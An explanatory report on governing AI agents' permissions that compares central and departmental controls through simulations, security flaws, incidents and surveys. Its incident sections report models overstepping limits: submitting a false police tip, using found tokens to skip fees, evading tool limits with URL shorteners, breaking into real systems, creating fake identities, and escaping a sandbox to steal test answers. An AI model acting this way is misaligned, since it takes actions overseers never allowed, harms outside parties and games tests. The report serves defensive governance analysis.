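Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated a central governance system with a register of agents, policy checks and automatic shutdown. They ran 1,000 six-month simulations for each of three fictional hospital organizations, which started with 4, 10 and 22 agents. Random problems arose each month, such as an agent reading more patient data than it needed or losing the employee responsible for it. The central system caught some of these problems before they became incidents.

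The central system had a 0.5% chance of an outage in any month. During an outage, its ability to detect problems fell by 70% and incident rates were about 2.8 times as high.

This result follows largely from the assumptions. In normal operation the system detected 62–74% of problems. Cutting that rate by 70% leaves 19–22%, so 2.1 to 3.0 times as many problems go undetected. If incidents rise in proportion, this accounts for the reported increase.

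In the same simulation, hospitals with no governance system had 2.3 to 2.7 times as many incidents as those with a working one, so an outage was about as bad as having no system. But if outages had a 0.5% chance of occurring each month, they would raise the long-run incident rate by only about 1%. In the simulation, then, hospitals would have fewer incidents with the central system than without it, even counting its outages.

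The simulated agents keep working while the controls are weak, so the model describes a system that largely fails open. If the system failed closed, the agents would cause fewer incidents, but stopping a sepsis monitor could harm patients, and the model doesn't include that harm. The model also can't represent a 43-minute outage, because its time steps are a month long.

Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the probabilities instead of measuring them, and that their outage model is simple. They recommend trying outage rates from 0.1% to 2%, but give the 2.8 figure only for 0.5%. They also did not simulate hospitals whose departments have different controls, so the study can't show whether a federated system would do better.

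### What an attacker gains from the central system

People notice an outage quickly because agents stop working. A compromise may go unnoticed for much longer, because the system keeps approving requests, including the attacker's. What the attacker can do depends on which part of the system is compromised:

| Compromised part | What the attacker could do at the insurer |
| --- | --- |
| Identity service | Pose as any employee or agent, in every department that trusts the service |
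| Policy engine | Approve any call that an agent makes, or block all of them |
| Gateway or credential broker | Copy the keys it holds and use them elsewhere, without any check by the engine |
| Log | Delete or change the evidence |

If an organization has 300 agents and a single central permission engine with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls permissions for all 300. With ten independent engines, each covering 30 agents and carrying the same 1% risk, there is a 9.6% chance that an attacker controls permissions for at least one group. The expected number of exposed agents is three either way. But independence is harder to achieve against attacks than against outages, because a method that works against one engine will probably work against the others if they all run the same software.

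In July 2025, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Each organization that uses Entra ID has a separate area called a tenant. Mollema wrote in *One Token to rule them all* that the flaw could have given an attacker full administrator access to almost every tenant in the world. It involved tokens that Microsoft's own services used to communicate with each other. The Stack reported that customers' conditional access policies, which set extra requirements for a login, did not apply to these tokens. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

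*Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants* (Harris, 2025) reported no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could have used it without leaving a trace, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

Separate departmental engines would not have contained such an attack if all of them relied on Entra ID. An attacker posing as finance's administrator could have changed finance's local rules as easily as head office's. Requiring two managers to approve a payment would not have helped either, because the attacker could have posed as both.

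Centralization also made the flaw easier to fix. Mollema reported it on July 14 and Microsoft patched it on July 17, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Customers did not have to do anything. If each department had run its own identity software with the same flaw, each would have had to install the fix itself.

The second case involved LiteLLM, widely used software that gives a company's programs access to hundreds of language models through one connection. A company that uses it as a central gateway may keep the keys for all its model suppliers there. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. FutureSearch first reported the attack to PyPI, and its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) found that these versions stole credentials.

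NHS Digital (2026) warned that the malicious code could take secrets from the affected machine, not just keys for language models, and that it ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. A routine update could therefore have exposed everything a company's central gateway was meant to protect.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, gives about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's times add up to three hours. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a university notice, reports that LiteLLM suspected the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were not affected, because that package used fixed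 versions of its components and did not fetch the malicious ones.

If the insurer's departments had used separate gateways, each gateway would have held fewer keys. But if all three had installed updates automatically, the attackers could still have collected every key in one morning. Using a fixed version and testing each update on one gateway first would have given better protection than separate gateways alone.

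### How to make central failures rarer and smaller

A central system can be far more reliable than the 99.9% engine. In a 2019 paper on Zanzibar, the system that stores permissions for many Google products, Pang, Caceres and colleagues reported availability above 99.999% over three years. At that rate, the insurer would lose at most 130 agent-minutes a month, a hundredth of what it would lose with ten ordinary engines. Zanzibar holds the permissions in one system, but runs on thousands of servers around the world. An insurer may find it easier to pay for one very reliable system than for three. A system with a good record can still fail because of a fault in shared data, as happened with Service Control, which also ran in many places.

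Google's main remedy for that kind of fault is to spread new data in stages, with enough time at each to detect problems. The insurer could apply a new minimum rule to 30 agents, wait an hour and then extend it to the rest. A bad rule would then stop only 30 agents at first, instead of all 300. Engines should also reject a rule with blank fields and keep using the last valid version, rather than crash.

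Gradual rollouts are too slow for urgent changes. If an agent is leaking customer files, head office can't wait an hour for a ban to reach every engine. One solution is a separate, fast channel that carries only simple, fixed-format commands to stop a named agent or tool. A mistake there would at worst interrupt work, and the format would be easy to test in advance.

Local caches let agents keep working through short interruptions, but they slow revocation. How much they help depends on how the 43 minutes are spread over the month. If the engine had twenty outages of about two minutes each, a five-minute cache could cover most of that time. In a single 43-minute outage, the same cache would leave agents blocked for at least 38 minutes. It would have helped little on June 12, 2025, when even the fastest regions took around 40 minutes to recover.

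Recovery can cause a second outage, as it did in Iowa. If all 300 agents retry their blocked calls as soon as the engine returns, they may overload it again. Google plans to have its systems wait a random, increasing time between attempts, and the insurer's harnesses could do the same. The payment identifiers in Wei and Xiong's model would prevent these retries from causing duplicate payments.

Dividing administrators' powers protects against a dishonest or compromised administrator. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or breach of trust can defeat them. At the insurer, a change to a payment rule could require approval from both head office and finance, and a third team could keep the log. In Shaw's system, a dishonest operator could delete up to several hundred of the newest records before a digital signature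 covered them. Shaw notes that detecting this would require evidence stored outside the operator's control.

Requiring two approvals adds little protection if the same identity service verifies both people, as the Entra ID flaw showed. At least one approval should depend on something separate, such as a physical security key that finance registers directly with the payment system. The insurer could also ask its bank to reject agent payments above a daily total. The bank would enforce that limit even if an attacker controlled all of the insurer's own permission systems.

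## What do incidents and surveys show about permissions in practice?

Most of the evidence on agents' permissions comes from experiments, simulations and reasoning. Since July 2026, however, several AI developers and a British government institute have described agents that acted on real systems in ways nobody had intended. To compare these cases, it helps to ask what the agent could do, who had granted it that ability, which check was missing or bypassed, and whether a central or a local check would have stopped it. In the most detailed accounts, the agent was taking a test or working for its own developer. These accounts show how agents get past weak limits, but an insurer's claims agents, for example, do different work under different pressures.

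### A form that no instruction covered

On July 18, 2026, an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

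Anthropic connected the test to the live web, which let the agent open the pages the test selected and fill in any forms it found there. Bot Mutiny reports that the agent's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but didn't ban submitting a form.

That list was text for a model to follow, so nothing outside the model enforced it, and it allowed whatever its authors had not thought to prohibit. Cedar, the rule language described earlier, denies any request that no rule permits. With that default, a rule could have let the agent read the police page without letting it send anything there. Better credentials would have made no difference, because the form didn't require a login.

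The check that worked was on the police website, which marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police the following week. The police criticized the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). An insurer that logged every form its agents submitted would have the same delay if nobody searched the log.

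### Ways around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, one of which includes the false tip. In the other three, models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shortening services to avoid limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

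Two of the incidents involved access tokens. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos 5 found working tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly. In a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

Nobody had meant to give the agent this access. The website owners had left tokens within its reach, and their servers accepted them. The agent couldn't have used tokens tied to a particular program's key, like the ones Google gives its agents. A gateway on the agent's side could also have rejected any outgoing request with a credential the company hadn't issued. An insurer would want that rule for its own systems too, because an agent searching shared folders may find passwords employees have left there.

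Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This matters for any permission system because a policy engine's denials are restrictions of that kind. It also supports Tallam's proposal to tie approvals to an action's effect rather than to one tool. The URL shorteners are a minor example, but they show that a limit inside one tool can fail when the agent has other ways to do the same thing.

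### One cut-off for every evaluation

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic will keep it off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

This is a central cut-off. It works even if nobody knows which evaluations have gaps in their instructions, and it doesn't rely on each team to fix its own. But it also blocks legitimate work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had to move some public evaluations offline or stop running them. If the insurer cut off outside email for all 300 agents after a leak, it would stop the leak, but the agents could no longer email plumbers.

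The cut-off also applies only to evaluations, while the researcher's statistics project appears to have been ordinary internal use. For such work, Anthropic is moving its agents to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment". It has also built software that blocked all the described cases in the company's testing. That is a useful minimum, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the testing doesn't show how well the software would block new kinds of cases.

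In April 2026, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority and temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. In August, the company concluded that this central effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

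Anthropic was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the standard. The insurer's head office would face the same problem if the claims department started an agent outside the company's gateways, because the central rules would not cover that agent.

### Internet access by mistake and on purpose

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth case. The testing company Irregular had built the tests, in which the models had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding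 between Anthropic and its partner.

Nobody had decided to grant the access. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. That configuration was wrong, no second check blocked the connection, and nobody had tested from inside the environment whether it was sealed.

Anthropic couldn't turn off access in another company's environment. It asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of minimum practices:

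- The test environment has no internet access by default, and any exception needs a way to detect and stop actions outside the agreed limits.
- The keys for the model stay outside the environment.
- The partner verifies the configuration before each evaluation.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as facts that might turn out to be false.
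- A monitor that knows the limits ends the run and alerts a person if the agent exceeds them.

The partner should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.

These practices work much like organization-wide minimum rules that departments apply at their own gateways. The same misunderstanding could arise at the insurer if head office and the claims department each assumed the other was blocking outside traffic. A test call from inside the claims network would reveal the mistake, which a written rule wouldn't do.

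By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar challenge. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It created fake online identities as part of an attempt to persuade a developer to approve malicious code, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

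AISI wanted the environment open, so checking that it was sealed would not have helped. AISI lacked a rule on what the agent could do online, such as which sites it could contact and whether it could create accounts. Internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time, so one shared default exposed every run. AISI has since changed that default. A central rule that is too permissive does damage wherever it applies, while a mistake by one test team would have affected only that team's runs.

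Even a correct rule can fail if the software that enforces it has a flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. They already had no permission to reach the internet, so changing who wrote or approved the rules would not have stopped them, though a second barrier without the same vulnerability might have.

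### Two business incidents and a demonstration

Cases from ordinary businesses are closer to the insurer's situation, but the accounts are often less detailed and come from companies with a product to sell. Okta, which sells identity software, summarizes several of these cases in a blog post.

In August 2025, an attacker stole access tokens for Drift, a sales chat product owned by Salesloft. The tokens connected Drift to its customers' other systems. According to Okta, some had stayed active for months after the work they were for had ended, and the breach affected more than 700 organizations. The attacker used an agent's credentials and didn't need to mislead the agent. The missing check was expiry or revocation, and the information needed for it was probably split between departments. The sales team would know that it had stopped using a connection, while a central security team would be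 more likely to have a list of active tokens.

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted 1,206 records. Okta says this took seconds and mentions a rate of 5,000 operations a minute. At that rate, deleting the records one at a time would take less than 15 seconds, so a person watching would have almost no time to react. Okta's summary doesn't say who gave the agent permission to delete the data or whether anyone had considered the risk. Requiring approval for bulk deletion would have prevented this, as would giving the agent a copy of the data to work on.

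Okta also counts a demonstration by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, among "six different failures" alongside real breaches. Readers could easily mistake it for a real incident, but nobody lost money. In the demonstration, a sub-agent hid a stock trade inside a routine response. This shows that such an attack is possible when authority doesn't narrow as agents delegate, but not how often it happens.

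Okta concludes that every agent security problem is a problem of identity and authorization, and it matches each failure with products it sells. The tokens support its argument. The false police tip supports only the part about authorization, because a rule about submissions could have stopped the model, but the model needed no identity to submit the form. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in the enforcement itself.

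### Would a central or a local check have stopped them?

In nearly every case, a check in either place could have been enough:

| Case | Possible central check | Possible local check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False police tip | A gateway lets agents read outside pages but not submit forms | The team running the test sets the same limit |
| Tokens found on websites | A gateway rejects credentials the company didn't issue | The project team lists the data sources its agent may use |
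| Test environment open by mistake | A central team tests every environment before use | The testing partner checks its own environment |
| AISI tests with internet access | A narrower default for all tests | A list of permitted sites for this challenge |
| Drift tokens | A company-wide search for unused tokens | The team that stops using a connection revokes its token |
| Replit deletion | A ban on bulk deletion without approval | The project gives its agent a copy of the data |

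The table relies on hindsight, which makes it easy to write a rule against each failure, and none of these accounts measures how much legitimate work the rule would block. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police. At the insurer, the same ban would stop a claims agent from booking a repair on a plumber's website, so the claims department would need an exception for approved firms.

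In these cases, central checks would help where a team had forgotten a token or left a line out of its instructions, while local checks would help where a shared default was too broad for the task, as in AISI's tests. For the open test environment, it mattered less where the check was than whether anyone had tested it.

### What people do with approval prompts

Requiring a person's approval could have stopped the false tip, the token cases and the deletion, if the person had refused. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission at each turn, and they approved about 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). Anthropic found that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they gave each one.

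These are real users, unlike the simulated ones in the MiniScope experiment, but their approval rate alone doesn't show that they were careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. Suppose the insurer's employees receive 540 requests a day, the lower estimate from that experiment, and approve 93% of them, refusing about 38. If five of the 540 were harmful, the insurer couldn't tell from the approval rate whether employees had refused those five. It could find out by adding a few test requests that employees ought to refuse but that would do no harm if approved.

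Trained reviewers also dismiss real problems. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes rejected the warnings as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This case involved training rather than permissions, but an employee judging whether an agent's request is safe can make the same mistake.

The stakes of each approval have also risen. In May 2026, Anthropic said it was routine to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

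### What companies report in surveys

Two surveys from 2026 asked companies about their agents' permissions. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on one of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers:

| What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| They let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year ago | 70% |
| They have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
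| They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| They deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| They had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |

The 70% figure includes any company that has stopped requiring human approval for at least one action, even if that action is low-risk. Only about three in ten companies would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without a human checking.

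The second and third rows show that at least 35% of respondents claim general visibility but can't audit every action (84 − 49). This may be because visibility can mean seeing which systems an agent connects to, while an audit requires a record of each call. After a leak, the insurer would need the call records to find out which customer files the agent had opened.

About a quarter of respondents reported each of three problems: an agent that connected to a system without security approval, one that got into data it shouldn't have seen, and one that started an action nobody had approved. These could be serious breaches or quickly corrected mistakes. The broader 75% figure is even harder to interpret because it includes "warning signs".

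Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they chose their two main controls, about a quarter picked defining what an agent may do, the smallest share for any option. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top. The false police tip shows the weakness of relying on instructions alone.

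Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that companies postpone limits because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. This is plausible, because an agent's needs can vary a lot between tasks. Nandakumara recommends a mixed arrangement in which the business leader who approved an agent is responsible for its results, and the head of security is responsible for its access and for how quickly the company can stop it. This is advice rather than a survey result, and Illumio has an interest in companies setting such limits because it sells software for isolating systems from each other.

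The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security executives at large companies. AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) gives these results:

| What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| An agent did something beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| An agent did so with measurable impact | 29.2% |
| They are confident that their agents don't exceed the permissions they need | 94% |
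| They apply least privilege | 32.7% |
| They can't fully track what agents did in the past 30 days | 46% |

At least 59% of respondents (65 + 94 − 100) must have reported both that an agent went beyond its scope and that they were confident their agents don't exceed the permissions they need. These answers may be consistent, because an agent can do something unintended with permissions it needs, as when the claims agent leaks bank details through two permitted calls. Some executives may also have fixed the problem before they answered.

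The figures on least privilege and confidence are harder to reconcile. If only a third of companies limit agents to the permissions their tasks require, it isn't clear why the others are confident. Companies could also mean anything by "applying least privilege" from giving each agent a separate account to granting new permissions for every task.

When an agent exceeds its scope, 32.2% of companies can detect and stop it automatically within minutes, while 54.5% do so manually, which takes hours. At 20 calls a minute, one of the insurer's agents could make 2,400 more calls in two hours. Faster revocation, such as a ten-second lease on permissions, prevents few of these calls if detection takes that long.

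AsiaAI.FYI doesn't name a sponsor for the EMA survey or quote the exact questions. It used AI to draft its summary from a story by iThome, a Taiwanese technology outlet, so the wording was both translated and summarized. The table is therefore a rough guide to what EMA asked.

If the respondents were random samples, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
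```

The 95% margin of sampling error is about 6.6 percentage points for the 65% of 202 executives and about 2.7 points for the 70% of 1,100 decision-makers. But people who answer a survey on agent security may be more worried about it than others, or have more agents, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. The surveys also measure shares of companies, so a company with one agent counts as much as one with thousands.

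In a third survey, by the consulting firm Deloitte, 21% of 3,235 business leaders said they had a mature governance model for autonomous agents, according to Okta. This figure can't be compared directly with EMA's 32.7%, because a company could apply least privilege without a mature governance model, or the reverse. None of the reported results separates companies that set permissions centrally from those that let departments set their own.

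### Why incident counts can't show how risky agents are

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many agents caused no incident. Companies seldom publish this, and when they do, the rates can differ widely. Two examples differ by a factor of almost 10,000. AISI had 9 incidents in 43 runs, a rate of about 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%). Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts where the company believed a model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000.

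Little of that difference comes from the model, since Mythos 5 was used in both. AISI enabled internet access in every run, while Anthropic included runs in which a model might have had access. AISI also counted any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organizations, whereas Anthropic's three cases all involved unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Neither rate would apply to an insurer's agents, because their work doesn't involve trying to break into simulated networks.

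The count of incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that later turned out to include a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Nineteen days after publishing that result, Anthropic found the false police tip, which it considers much less serious.

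Public databases can fall behind such corrections. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes three affected organizations and dates the incidents between April and July 2026. It predates the disclosure of the fourth case. Anyone relying on it would get both the number of incidents and the period wrong.

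Disclosure is also selective. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave fewer details for the same reason. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Companies that never search their records have nothing to disclose, so they may appear safer than companies that search.

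Differences in logging would distort any simple comparison of reported incidents under central and federated permissions. A company with one complete log can find more of its incidents than a company with three incompatible logs. If both had the same number of incidents, the centralized company would probably report more and look less safe.

The insurer could collect better evidence from its own agents. For each incident, it could record who wrote the relevant rule, which engine allowed the call, and how many similar calls caused no harm. It would also need to search the claims, finance and personnel logs in the same way, so that a department with better records didn't look worse just because it found more incidents.
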